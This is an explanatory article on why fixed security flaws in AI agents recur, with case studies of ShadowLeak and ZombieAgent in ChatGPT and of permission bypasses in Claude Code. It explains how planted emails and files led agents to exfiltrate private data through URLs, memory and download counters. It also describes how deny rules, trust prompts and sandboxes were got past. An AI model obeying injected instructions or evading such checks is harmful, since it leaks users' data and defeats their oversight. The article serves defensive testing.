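# Regression testing of AI agent security: why fixed vulnerabilities recur and how to catch them

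## What a fixed vulnerability in an AI agent is, and how it comes back

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, that acts over several steps to carry out a task for a user. Developers fix security flaws in agents, as they do in other software, but sometimes the same harm becomes possible again weeks or months later. In ordinary software, the standard way to catch this is regression testing. After fixing a flaw, developers keep the test that exposed it and run it again after every later change. A collection of these tests is called a regression suite. Regression testing is harder with agents because much of an agent isn't program code, and because the same agent may respond differently to the same input.

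### The parts of an agent

An imaginary email assistant summarises a user's inbox, drafts replies and forwards messages on request. Seven of its parts matter for security, and each can change while the others stay the same.

| Part | What it does in the email assistant | How it can change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads text and chooses the next step | The provider switches to a new version |
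| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | A developer shortens or rewords it |
| Agent harness | Runs the model's tool calls and enforces permissions | A programmer reorganises the code |
| Tools | Search the inbox, send mail, open the calendar | An outside supplier alters what a tool does or returns |
| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier sessions | Ordinary use adds a note |
| Retrieved documents | Supply the emails, attachments and web pages for a task | Anyone sends the user an email |
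| Safeguards | Screen incoming mail or ask the user to confirm an action | A vendor retrains the screening classifier |

The assistant's developer might write only the system prompt and the agent harness. The model usually comes from another company, and the retrieved documents change whenever a stranger sends a message. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists model updates and changes to tool registries, the catalogues from which some agents pick their tools, among the events that invalidate an earlier security evaluation even though the code hasn't changed.

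Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, draw an even wider boundary that includes monitoring software and human operators. They trace these vulnerabilities to how information and authority pass between the parts, so evaluating the model alone doesn't establish whether the agent is safe. Text that is harmless in a chatbot may be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

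### Prompt injection and attack success rate

The attack that matters most here is prompt injection: instructions hidden in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, which try to make it act against its user. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, locates the cause in the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The user's request and the stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model may follow either. (Jailbreaking is a related term. As Natanzi and Tang use it, it means getting a model to violate its safety policies, whereas an injected instruction may ask for something as innocent-looking as forwarding a message.)

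In an attack on the email assistant, a stranger sends the user a message with hidden instructions to collect private mail and send it to an outside address. When the user later asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the message and carries out the stranger's instructions along with the user's. The Frontier Model Forum uses nearly the same case and points out that the assistant must be able to read untrusted content, reach private data, and communicate with the outside. The attack fails if any one of these abilities is missing, so a new tool can create a vulnerability by itself. For example, an assistant that could only read and summarise mail becomes exploitable when a developer gives it permission to send.

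Attack success rate, the usual measure of how exposed an agent is, is the share of attack attempts in a stated test that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose the developers run 200 attempts against the assistant, each with a planted email followed by an ordinary request, and private mail leaves the account in 40 of them. The rate is 20%. The developers then add a classifier that screens incoming mail for hidden instructions, and they tell the model in the system prompt to treat email text as information only. When they repeat the test, 4 of 200 attempts succeed, and they record the vulnerability as fixed at 2%.

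"Fixed" means less here than in most software. The attack works less often, but an attacker who sends fifty such emails would still get one through on average. The success rate also depends on the test. A different set of planted emails, or an attacker who rewrites each email after seeing it fail, could produce a very different rate against the same assistant.

### Four forms of recurrence

Recurrence is the return of a harm that someone had recorded as fixed. It takes four forms, and rerunning the original test would reveal only some of them.

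- Reintroduction: a later change undoes the protection. Somebody tidies the system prompt and cuts the sentence about emails, or the provider brings in a new model on which that sentence has less effect, and the rate climbs back towards 20%. The original test catches this if someone runs it.
- Bypass: the harm returns by another route while the original fix still works as written. The classifier still stops emails that ask for a forward, but a differently built email gets the assistant to put private text into a web address and open it. The original test goes on passing.
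- Unpatched copy: the same flaw existed in a second place that the fix never reached. The company's phone app, say, has its own mail-reading code and no classifier. The original test passes here too, because it runs against the desktop version.
- Unproven fix: the record says that the fix works because a test passed by chance. Had the developers made only ten attempts, all ten would have failed against the *unfixed* assistant about 11% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). In this form nothing has really come back, since the harm never went away. A longer run of the same test exposes it.

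### OpenSSH: a protection lost after fourteen years

One well-documented case of a fixed vulnerability coming back is in OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to Linux and other Unix-like machines remotely. In 2006 Mark Dowd reported a flaw in its server, now catalogued as CVE-2006-5051 (CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities). When someone connects and doesn't log in within a time limit, a timer interrupts the server, whatever it is doing, and starts a short routine called a signal handler. In the flawed versions, this handler called functions that are unsafe to run during an interruption. MITRE's *CWE-479*, an entry in a public catalogue of programming weaknesses, gives syslog() as an example, a function that writes log messages and allocates memory for itself. If the interruption arrives while the program is already allocating memory, the handler's call to syslog()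 can corrupt that memory in a way that an attacker can exploit.

According to OpenSSH's list of security issues, version 4.4 fixed the flaw on 27 September 2006. The patch put a conditional guard around the logging code, so that the function called by the handler did nothing except exit. In October 2020, a developer accidentally removed the guard while revising the logging code, according to *regreSSHion* (2024), the advisory in which the security company Qualys announced the flaw's return. The change reached users on 3 March 2021 in OpenSSH's *release 8.5* (2021), whose security notes cover two unrelated problems. Every portable version from 8.5p1 to 9.7p1 had the flaw again (the "p" marks the edition for systems other than OpenBSD; OpenBSD itself was not affected). OpenSSH fixed the flaw in *release 9.8* (2024) on 1 July 2024 and rated it critical, and it now had a second number, CVE-2024-6387.

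The fix held for more than fourteen years, and the vulnerability then remained open for three years and four months. Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) reports over 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the internet and describes the incident as a lesson in the importance of regression testing.

Replaying the attack once and checking that it fails would have been an almost worthless regression test. The attack depends on the timer going off at exactly the wrong instant, and Qualys needed about 10,000 tries on average to hit it, so the test would have passed about 9,999 times in 10,000 even on a vulnerable server. A useful test would have examined the code and stopped the build whenever a signal handler could reach a function that isn't safe there. MITRE rates automated static analysis, which inspects source code without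 running it, as highly effective against this class of flaw, but says such tools find only some instances. A simpler check that this one function still does nothing but exit would also have caught the regression in October 2020. Ullrich (2024), in *SSH "regreSSHion" Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH*, gives two general reasons why old flaws return: developers add no test for the fix, or they leave no comment explaining a check and a later developer deletes the check as unnecessary.

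OpenSSH's developers had a warning about two months after version 8.5 came out, when they handled a bug report about misbehaviour in the same signal handler. One of them wondered in writing why the problem hadn't occurred before. They changed the call in the server's low-privilege process but not the more dangerous one in the privileged process. Three years later, security researcher Solar Designer (2024) connected the report to the vulnerability on the oss-security mailing list, and Qualys confirmed that the cause was the same. If a test with "CVE-2006-5051" in its name had failed, the developer would have had the answer immediately.

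Two related flaws resemble other forms of recurrence. While reviewing Qualys' findings, Solar Designer found that Red Hat's edition of OpenSSH had added auditing code to the function that the 2021 change had put in place, which made the low-privilege process vulnerable as well. This flaw, CVE-2024-6409, was made public a week after the first announcement. One of the stopgap measures for the main flaw didn't fully work against it, so an administrator could deal with the first and remain exposed through the second, much as with an unpatched copy. In the 2000s, Debian shipped its own patch for the original flaw, CVE-2006-5051, but the patch never worked because it still called unsafe functions from the handler. NVD's *CVE-2008-4109 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes this to an incorrect fix.

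### What is different about agents

Whether an attack on the OpenSSH flaw worked also varied by chance, so replaying the attack was not an exact test. But the cause was a few lines of readable code, which a test could check exactly. In an agent's model, the tendency to follow a stranger's instructions is spread across billions of numbers set during training, so a developer can't fix it by restoring a missing guard.

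Developers can train the model further, reword its instructions, or put safeguards around it. The Frontier Model Forum separates deterministic controls, which enforce a rule every time, from probabilistic ones such as classifiers, which only lower the odds of a successful attack. The type of control determines what kind of regression test is possible later. If the agent harness lets the email assistant send mail only to addresses that the user has approved, a programmer can test that rule much as they would test OpenSSH, and the result doesn't vary. However, the assistant becomes less convenient because it can no longer write to anyone new without asking. A classifier or an extra sentence in the system prompt keeps the assistant more useful, but developers then have to estimate how often attacks succeed.

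Estimating a rate is difficult because results vary between runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that a test may pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system. Programmers call such a test flaky and treat it as a nuisance to repair in conventional software, but flakiness is normal in agents. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), a study of agents that write software, found that about one outcome in eight differed between repetitions of a task on DNS, the internet's address directory.

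*Chronicle* (2026) observes that running an agent again rarely reproduces the sequence of model and tool calls that led to a failure, so it records the incident and replays the recording. Its method runs new code at chosen points of the recorded run and takes everything else from the record. On six recorded failures, full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions without calling the model. This repeatability makes replay well suited to regression tests of changes to the agent harness. But where the model's answers come from the recording, the test can't show how a later model would answer.

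A provider may well change its model without announcing it. In a constructed example from *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent routes 93% of customer tickets correctly on Monday, the provider silently updates the model, and on Wednesday the agent routes only 71% correctly, with no alert. Anyone could look up the commit that removed OpenSSH's guard, but a company that rents its model has no such log. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite that runs automatically after a change of provider, model version, prompt template or retrieval ranking, and after major updates to the document collection. Those triggers help only with changes the company hears about, which is a good reason to run the suite on a schedule as well.

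Regression tests for agents also need a different definition of failure. If the recorded attack success rate is 2%, one successful attack in the next test is no evidence that anything has got worse. *AgentAssay* therefore defines a regression as a statistically significant degradation. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an argument by Ma and colleagues that a single test case is too fine a unit for language models and a total score too coarse, so testers should track slices, which are groups of related cases on which the model behaves alike. For example, the email assistant's low total of 4 successful attacks in 200 attempts could mask a weakness in one slice. If all four came from the twenty attempts that hid their instructions in an attachment, attacks through attachments have a success rate of 20%, and the fix did little or nothing to stop them.

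### What a passing test establishes

A pass is evidence about particular attacks against a particular configuration over a particular number of runs. For the email assistant, a full statement would be something like "These 200 planted emails succeeded four times against this model version with this system prompt and these tools, memory contents and safeguards." Without a record of the configuration, nobody can tell later whether a worse result comes from a changed agent or a changed test.

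Passing the tests is little evidence that an agent can resist attacks outside the list. Natanzi and Tang note that attackers get past filters by changing the formatting, script or language of a message while keeping its meaning, and that many real attacks combine several techniques. Tests of whether software does its job are also weak evidence that it is secure. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, programs passed their public tests but remained exploitable, so the study recommends including adversarial tests in the routine checks that run on each change.

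A pass may also be meaningless because the test could never have failed. *When Talk Isn't Code* recommends trying a test's pass-or-fail rule on a reference program known to be secure, to make sure the rule doesn't reject secure code. Running the new regression test against the version from before the fix is the reverse check, and it takes just as little effort. For the email assistant, the result should be near 20%. A single replay of the OpenSSH attack would have passed on a server that was still vulnerable, so the developers would have known to write a different test.

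## ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent: a patched ChatGPT data leak that returned

In 2025 the security company Radware showed twice that a stranger's email could make ChatGPT send out a user's private data. OpenAI patched the first flaw, ShadowLeak, in August. By late September Radware had found a second flaw, ZombieAgent, which allowed the same kind of leak without breaking the rule OpenAI had introduced.

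| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Radware reports ShadowLeak through Bugcrowd, a platform for vulnerability reports |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI patches ShadowLeak |
| 3 September 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges ShadowLeak and marks the report as resolved |
| 18 September 2025 | Radware makes ShadowLeak public |
| 26 September 2025 | Radware reports ZombieAgent |
| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI fixes ZombieAgent |
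| 8 January 2026 | Radware makes ZombieAgent public |

### The first leak

ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. It can read the web, and also a user's mailbox if the user connects one. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, while the agent worked on an ordinary request, hidden instructions in an email could make it collect personal details from other messages and send them to an outside server. The user didn't have to open the email or click anything.

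The agent runs on OpenAI's computers, so the data leaked from there without crossing the customer's network. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory for companies, warns that the affected organisation therefore has no traffic to monitor and no evidence to examine afterwards.

According to the advisory, a simple version of the attack worked about half the time. Radware's technical post reports a 100% success rate "in repeated tests" for the final version. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints much of a ShadowLeak email and puts its success rate at 50%. None of the three sources gives the number of attempts.

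ChatGPT had leaked data through web addresses before ShadowLeak. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, describes a leak of this kind that the blogger reported in early 2023. OpenAI began checking addresses that December but left the check out of its macOS and iOS apps. Radware found a similar gap in 2025. OpenAI restricted which images ChatGPT could load in the user's window, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on the pages that Deep Research opened by itself. ShadowLeak therefore looks much like the older flaw, left unpatched in Deep Research.

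### Two dates for one fix

According to Radware's timeline, OpenAI patched ShadowLeak in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and closed the report on 3 September, which explains why some accounts date the fix to August and others to September. Radware (2025), the company's press release, also gives 3 September as the day OpenAI notified it of the fix. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* says OpenAI announced the fix by early August, which conflicts with Radware hearing nothing until September. Radware's own dated log is the better evidence.

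The ZombieAgent report came seven or eight weeks after the early August patch but only 23 days after the 3 September notice, so the measured time to recurrence depends on the starting date.

### What the first fix forbade

In ShadowLeak, the agent added private data to the end of a web address and then opened that address, which sent the data to whoever ran the server. OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the rule as allowing ChatGPT to open an address only exactly as it had received it, even when told to add something.

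ZombieAgent got around this by supplying many finished addresses in advance. The attacker knew what each address stood for, and could work out the private data from which ones the agent opened and in what order. ChatGPT never broke OpenAI's rule, because the rule restricted what the agent could write in an address, not which of the supplied addresses it could open.

Embrace The Red had publicly described the idea behind this weakness in 2023, well before the patch. The route was therefore probably already open when OpenAI introduced the rule, before Radware reported it on 26 September.

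### Memory and connected services

Radware's second report also covered Connectors, the feature that links ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. Each connected service holds data worth stealing, and an attacker can leave instructions there.

ChatGPT's memory, which is on by default, let the attack persist across chats. Radware showed that a file the user shared only once could add malicious instructions to memory, which made ChatGPT leak data in later chats as well. Radware also used this access to alter a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice even though no data leaked.

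OpenAI had foreseen some of this danger. Once a chat had used Connectors, ChatGPT could not use memory in that chat, and it could not open an attacker's addresses from memory. But here too, OpenAI had blocked only one sequence of actions. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connected service, which led to the same result.

### The second fix

TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware gave the date of the second fix but didn't explain how it worked. The most specific account is in Punto Informatico's *ZombieAgent*, an Italian news report, which says that ChatGPT no longer opens links from an email unless the user supplied them directly. That blocks the email version of the attack. Taken literally, that rule would not cover links in a shared file, which Radware had also used successfully.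 But Radware lists the whole finding as fixed, so OpenAI may have made other changes at the same time.

Six weeks later, OpenAI described a broader protection in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), which doesn't mention ZombieAgent. A separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations, crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds. An agent may automatically open an address on that list, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, either the agent must look for another source or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it.

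This rule applies wherever the agent found the link. OpenAI claims only that it prevents quiet leaks through the address itself, not that the pages are safe to read. Embrace The Red calls it a significant improvement but not a complete solution, because an attacker could still leak information by having the agent choose among addresses that are already public. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its technical paper on the rule. Embrace The Red suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would limit how much it could leak.

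It is unclear when the broader rule took effect. Embrace The Red dates the new measures to around August 2025, yet Radware's ready-made addresses still worked in late September. Either the check did not yet cover links in email, or Radware's addresses could pass it. Embrace The Red also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the protection and may build features without it, which would create more unpatched copies.

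### How Radware and OpenAI see the fixes

Radware regards guardrails like these as patches for specific attacks. After ShadowLeak, it confirmed to SecurityWeek that the original attack no longer worked but said a fairly large threat surface remained. In January 2026, eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reported that Zvika Babo, who found ZombieAgent, likewise thinks the core risks of prompt injection remain even with the fixes.

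Radware has a commercial interest in this view because it sells security products, and its technical posts on both flaws invite readers to try its protection for AI agents. In the press release on ZombieAgent (Radware, 2026), an executive says attackers are already exploiting the "blind spot" around agents, but the release gives no example. Radware had told The Record that it saw no real-world use of ShadowLeak. The evidence is stronger for the vulnerabilities than for the warnings, because Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent and OpenAI patched both flaws.

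OpenAI doesn't really dispute the diagnosis. Its spokesperson told The Record that the company continually improves its safeguards against prompt injection and welcomes researchers' adversarial tests. In January 2026 it called leaks of this kind an ongoing engineering problem, "not a one-time fix". By March it was arguing that filters usually miss well-developed attacks, so developers should limit the damage a deceived agent can do. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT by checking whether information from a conversation would reach a third party, then blocking the transfer or asking the user to confirm it. It also continues to train its models against such attacks.

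### Testing for an attack and testing for a harm

The ZombieAgent case is a bypass, since the address rule was still in force where the second attack took place.

A regression test built from Radware's first report would plant the original email, ask Deep Research for a summary, and check that no address the agent opens contains the employee's details. This test would have failed in June 2025 and passed after the August patch, including every day from 26 September to 16 December, while ZombieAgent worked. Adding a ZombieAgent email to the test would not have made it fail, because the test only looks for the employee's details in addresses, and none of the addresses in that attack contained them.

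A test for the harm asserts that no private data leaves by any route. For Deep Research it could run as follows:

1. Fill a test mailbox with ordinary messages and one invented employee record. Add a message from a varied collection of attacks, including some that supply finished addresses. Switch on the same connected services and memory that users have.
2. Ask for a summary of the inbox. Then open a new chat and ask something unrelated, in case the attack has altered the memory.
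3. Record everything that leaves the session, including web requests, images, address lookups, outgoing messages and anything written to storage that another account can read.
4. Fail the test if any of this depends on the invented record, whether or not the record itself appears in it.

The last condition catches ZombieAgent. Searching the outgoing traffic for the employee's name would miss it, and would also miss the strongest version of ShadowLeak, which sent the data in encoded form. The condition is easy to enforce when the task is only to summarise an inbox, because the agent has no reason to contact an unfamiliar server and any such contact is a failure.

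Research tasks are harder to judge because the agent has to browse. Testers can run the same task with two different invented records and compare the traffic. If the agent opens an unfamiliar address in 45 of 50 runs with one record and in 2 of 50 with the other, those visits reveal something about the record even if the address contains nothing private. Computer scientists use the term noninterference for the requirement that changing a secret should not change what an outsider can observe. With an agent, testers have to compare rates over many runs. The test will also raise some false alarms, such as when the agent looks up a supplier named in an email, and the developers must decide whether users would want that.

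A test with a broad pass rule can still miss a vulnerability if its set of attacks is too narrow. With only the original ShadowLeak email as input, this test would also have passed in September, because ChatGPT no longer followed that email's instructions. Developers need to keep adding attacks, and they could have found the missing one before the August patch in the 2023 description on Embrace The Red.

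OpenAI could also replace the model in the test with a short program that tries to leak the record through every action the agent harness permits. The result would then not depend on finding the right words to deceive the model. If the program leaks any of the record, the limits around the model are too weak. This test fits OpenAI's stated aim of containing the damage after a successful deception, and it is repeatable for the parts of the system that enforce fixed rules.

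The original replay is still worth keeping because, if it fails again, developers know that the August protection has stopped working. A failure of the broader test shows only that data leaked.

### Later leaks by other routes

The security company Check Point later showed that ChatGPT could also leak private data through DNS lookups. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* dates OpenAI's patch to 20 February 2026, less than a month after OpenAI published its rule on public addresses. That rule governs which pages an agent may load, so it doesn't cover leaks through DNS.

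Check Point next found a leak that didn't need an outside server. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI kept different users' sessions apart but let them all reach one internal service for software packages. Through that service, an attacker could pass instructions to a victim's session and collect Gmail data in return. The only visible sign was a small notice that ChatGPT had used Gmail. OpenAI has since retired the service. A test that watched only traffic to the outside internet would have missed this leak, so the recording in step 3 has to include shared storage.

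The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (November 2026) reported another patched flaw, in the feature that previews web code. The flaw let chat data leak despite Lockdown Mode, which places extra restrictions on ChatGPT.

Anthropic's Claude had a comparable problem with a rule about exact addresses. Willison (2026) explains that Claude's page-reading tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that the companion search tool had returned. He had admired this defence against data leaks, but in July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

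## Claude Code: repeated fixes to the same permission checks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, so Anthropic uses permission checks to limit what the model can do. During 2026, outside researchers repeatedly found gaps in those checks. Some gaps appeared when Anthropic changed the code for another reason, and others were closely related to a gap the company had just fixed.

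### How the agent harness decides whether a command may run

To run a command, the model writes it as text, and the agent harness decides whether to execute it. *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, describes three kinds of rule that developers can set. A deny rule blocks a command, an allow rule lets it run without approval, and an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user each time. A developer might deny curl, a program that sends and fetches data over the internet, and allow git, which tracks versions of code. One line can chain dozens of commands, so the harness has to split the line and check each part against the rules.

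Claude Code also asks whether the user trusts a folder before it applies the settings inside. Those settings can include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. Without this check, a stranger's folder could start a program as soon as someone opened it. A sandbox limits which files a running command can change.

These checks are ordinary program code, so a tester can feed commands to them without calling the model, and a single wrong decision counts as a failure. But after Claude Code's source code leaked in spring 2026, Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium said in IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) that many of its defences depend instead on the model's judgement, through instructions such as "be careful".

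Anthropic checks changes to Claude Code through several layers of automated verification, AI reviews, and human approval that depends on the risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic aims to cut manual review time without causing more regressions. But automated checks catch a lost protection only if somebody has written a test for it.

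### Deny rules that stopped working after fifty commands

On 2 April 2026 Adversa disclosed that Claude Code stopped enforcing deny rules on very long chains of commands. The cause was a performance fix. The interface had been freezing while the agent harness analysed every part of a long chain, so Anthropic's engineers capped the analysis at 50 parts. For longer chains, Claude Code asked the user for permission without checking the deny rules. In a code comment, the engineers called this a safe default because people don't normally write commands that long. But a malicious project file can get the model to write one.

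Adversa AI ran two tests with a rule that denied curl. Claude Code refused to run curl by itself. When the testers put 50 commands that do nothing in front of it, Claude Code reported that there were too many parts to check and asked whether to proceed, instead of blocking the command. According to Adversa, automated environments approve such prompts without a human, which would make the flaw much worse, but neither test covered that case. Security vendors quoted by IT Brief New Zealand gave the same warning without adding a test of their own.

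Adversa also found that Anthropic's codebase already contained a newer command parser that checked the deny rules before giving up on a long chain. This makes the flaw an unpatched copy, since the correct logic existed but the public builds didn't use it. The claim about the newer parser rests on Adversa's reading of the leaked source, and the tests confirm only how the public version behaved. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's engineers wrote the newer parser to close a known hole or happened to put the steps in a safer order.

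The flaw is also partly a reintroduction. The 50-part limit removed a protection that had covered longer chains, much as the revision of OpenSSH's logging code removed the guard there. In both cases the developers were working on something else.

Adversa blames the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and predicts that it will lead vendors to skip more security checks. Its own evidence doesn't support that explanation very well. The problem in Anthropic's internal ticket was a frozen interface, and Adversa's preferred fix is to compare every part with the deny rules before applying the limit, because this comparison is "cheap string matching". That matching doesn't involve the model, and Anthropic could have enforced the deny rules while keeping the interface fast.

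On 4 April Adversa added a note that version 2.1.90 had "seemingly" fixed the flaw. VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* also reports that Anthropic shipped a fix.

A regression test that only tried curl by itself would have passed the whole time. A better test puts the command forbidden by each deny rule at different positions in chains of many lengths and requires a refusal every time. It would have exposed the limit even if the tester didn't know it was 50. Developers with two parsers can also run the same commands through both and investigate every disagreement. Either test has to cover the build that customers receive. Adversa believes that Anthropic used the newer parser in some internal versions, and employees using those versions would never have seen the problem.

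### A trust check that failed after an update

One release seems to have introduced another flaw. Git lets a developer keep several working copies of one project, and a small file in each copy points to the data they share. Claude Code used this file to decide whether a folder belonged to a project that the user already trusted, but it didn't check that the file was genuine. An attacker who knew or guessed a location that the victim trusted could publish a project whose file pointed there. If the victim downloaded the project and started Claude Code in it, the trust prompt never appeared and the attacker's hooks ran immediately.

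NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) lists Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 as affected, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in 2.1.84. The starting version suggests that a change in 2.1.63 introduced the flaw, but this evidence is indirect because the advisory doesn't identify the change.

The range also overlaps with that of CVE-2026-39861, a sandbox escape. GCVE's *Claude Code*, a page of public vulnerability records, lists every version before 2.1.64 as affected by it. A developer who updated from 2.1.62 to 2.1.64 to get the sandbox fix therefore acquired the trust flaw, and every version before 2.1.84 had at least one of the two flaws.

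*The Claude Code CVE That Should Change How You Review AI-Generated Code* describes two earlier flaws, disclosed by Check Point and since patched, in which Claude Code failed to wait for the user's approval. CVE-2025-59536 let a downloaded project run code as soon as someone started Claude Code in it. CVE-2026-21852 caused Claude Code to send the user's traffic, including the credentials for Anthropic's service, to an attacker's server before asking whether the user trusted the project.

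Replaying those two attacks would not have exposed CVE-2026-40068, because it worked through a different file. A test for the harm would open an untrusted project and fail if any of the project's code ran, or any data left the computer, before the user answered the trust prompt. To catch this vulnerability, the test would still need a project with a forged git file among its inputs. The best time to add a project with a forged file is when a developer makes the trust check depend on that file, because the developer then knows which file an attacker would want to forge.

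### Three rounds against Claude Code Action

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, repeatedly broke the security of Claude Code Action while Anthropic was fixing it. The product runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub, where it can sort bug reports or review proposed changes. Anyone can write a bug report on a public project, so the agent reads text from strangers, often without a human approving each step, while its job has access to secrets such as the project's access keys.

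Meged tested the configuration that Anthropic used for Claude Code's own public project. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged found three flaws, each after Anthropic had patched the previous one.

1. Anthropic ran 23 checks on each command for hidden instructions to the command line. One git option passed as harmless text, but git treated it as the location of a program and ran that program. Anthropic responded by taking away the agent's access to the command line.
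2. Meged then got the secrets out through commands that the agent harness approved automatically because they only read data.
3. After Anthropic closed that route, he used the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Claude Code's page-reading tool could open any page there without asking.

The last route resembles ZombieAgent. The agent's visits changed numbers that anyone could look up, so it could leak a secret without sending it to the attacker's server. Meged told Help Net Security that this channel still worked after every earlier fix and left no logs (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*).

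These were bypasses, so tests that replayed the earlier attacks would have passed after every round of fixes. Meged says the patches helped him: "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved". But they didn't create the route through Hugging Face. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* dates that flaw to version 0.2.54, and Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. It was open the whole time the trust flaw described above existed, and a review of everything the agent harness approved in advance could have found it at any point.

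RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security also tested Claude Code Action and reported in January that a single bug report could let an attacker take over a vulnerable public project. Anthropic's own project used the same setup, so an attacker could have put malicious code into Claude Code Action itself and reached the projects that depend on it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days but kept hardening the product through the spring.

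### Flaws with a shared cause

One good test can cover several flaws if they have the same cause, while flaws that only look alike need a test each.

The clearest shared cause involves symlinks, which are files that redirect a program to another location. In CVE-2026-39861, a command inside the sandbox could create a symlink that pointed outside the project. When Claude Code later wrote to that path from outside the sandbox, it followed the link and changed a file it should not have touched. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists two more symlink flaws under version 2.1.251, released by late August 2026. In one, someone could swap in a symlink after the permission check but before Claude Code opened the file. In the other, the search tools ignored a deny rule if they reached the protected file through a symlink.

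The three cases affected different tools, but in each one the agent harness approved a path by its name and then used whatever the name led to. A root-cause fix would find the real file, check it, and keep using that same file until the operation finished. The matching regression test would run every tool that touches files against the same set of misleading links, including links whose targets change during the operation.

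Another cause, leaving open a second route to the same secrets, appeared in products from Anthropic and Google. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic removed secrets from the environment of command-line programs (the settings a program inherits when it starts) but didn't give the file-reading tool the same protection. That tool could open a system file listing the original environment, including the key for Anthropic's service. This is an unpatched copy within one agent. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* gives the fixed version as 2.1.128. Meged found a similar flaw in Google's Gemini CLI, where a program started without the secrets could read them from the program that had started it. Meged's second round against Claude Code Action also used read access, but the published accounts don't establish that it used the flaw Microsoft reported.

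Three other flaws look alike because in each one Claude Code accepted an attacker's settings as legitimate. In CVE-2026-40068, the forged git file led it to do so. In CVE-2026-35603, which affected shared Windows computers, Claude Code loaded settings for all users from a folder that any of them could create. In CVE-2026-47751, Claude Code Action loaded settings from a pull request, a proposed change that may come from a stranger. The mistakes were in separate pieces of code, so fixing one would not have fixed the others.

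The repair for CVE-2026-47751 is a good example of a root-cause fix. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47751*, version 1.0.74 restores the settings from the project's own approved copy before Claude Code starts, so a stranger's changes to them never take effect. Trying to recognise dangerous settings in the pull request would have left room for more bypasses. The fix is also easy to test by putting altered settings in a pull request and checking that Claude Code loaded the originals. It covers only the named settings files, so Anthropic would have to extend it if Claude Code began reading settings from somewhere else.

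| Made public in 2026 | Flaw | What went wrong | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Adversa's finding | Deny rules lapsed on long chains | Public builds before the fix | 2.1.90, apparently |
| 17 April | CVE-2026-35603 | Any local Windows user could supply settings for everyone | Before 2.1.75 | 2.1.75 |
| 21 April | CVE-2026-39861 | A symlink led out of the sandbox | Before 2.1.64 | 2.1.64 |
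| 24 April | CVE-2026-40068 | A forged git file skipped the trust question | 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 | 2.1.84 |
| 5 June | Microsoft's finding | The file-reading tool could reach hidden secrets | Before 2.1.128 | 2.1.128 |
| 10 June | CVE-2026-47751 | A pull request could supply settings | Claude Code Action before 1.0.74 | Action 1.0.74 |
| June | RyotaK's findings | A bug report could lead to a takeover | Claude Code Action before 1.0.94 | Action 1.0.94 |
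| Late July | CVE-2026-54316 | Claude Code approved all of Hugging Face in advance | 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 | 2.1.163 |
| By late August | Two changelog entries | Symlinks defeated file checks and deny rules | Before 2.1.251 | 2.1.251 |

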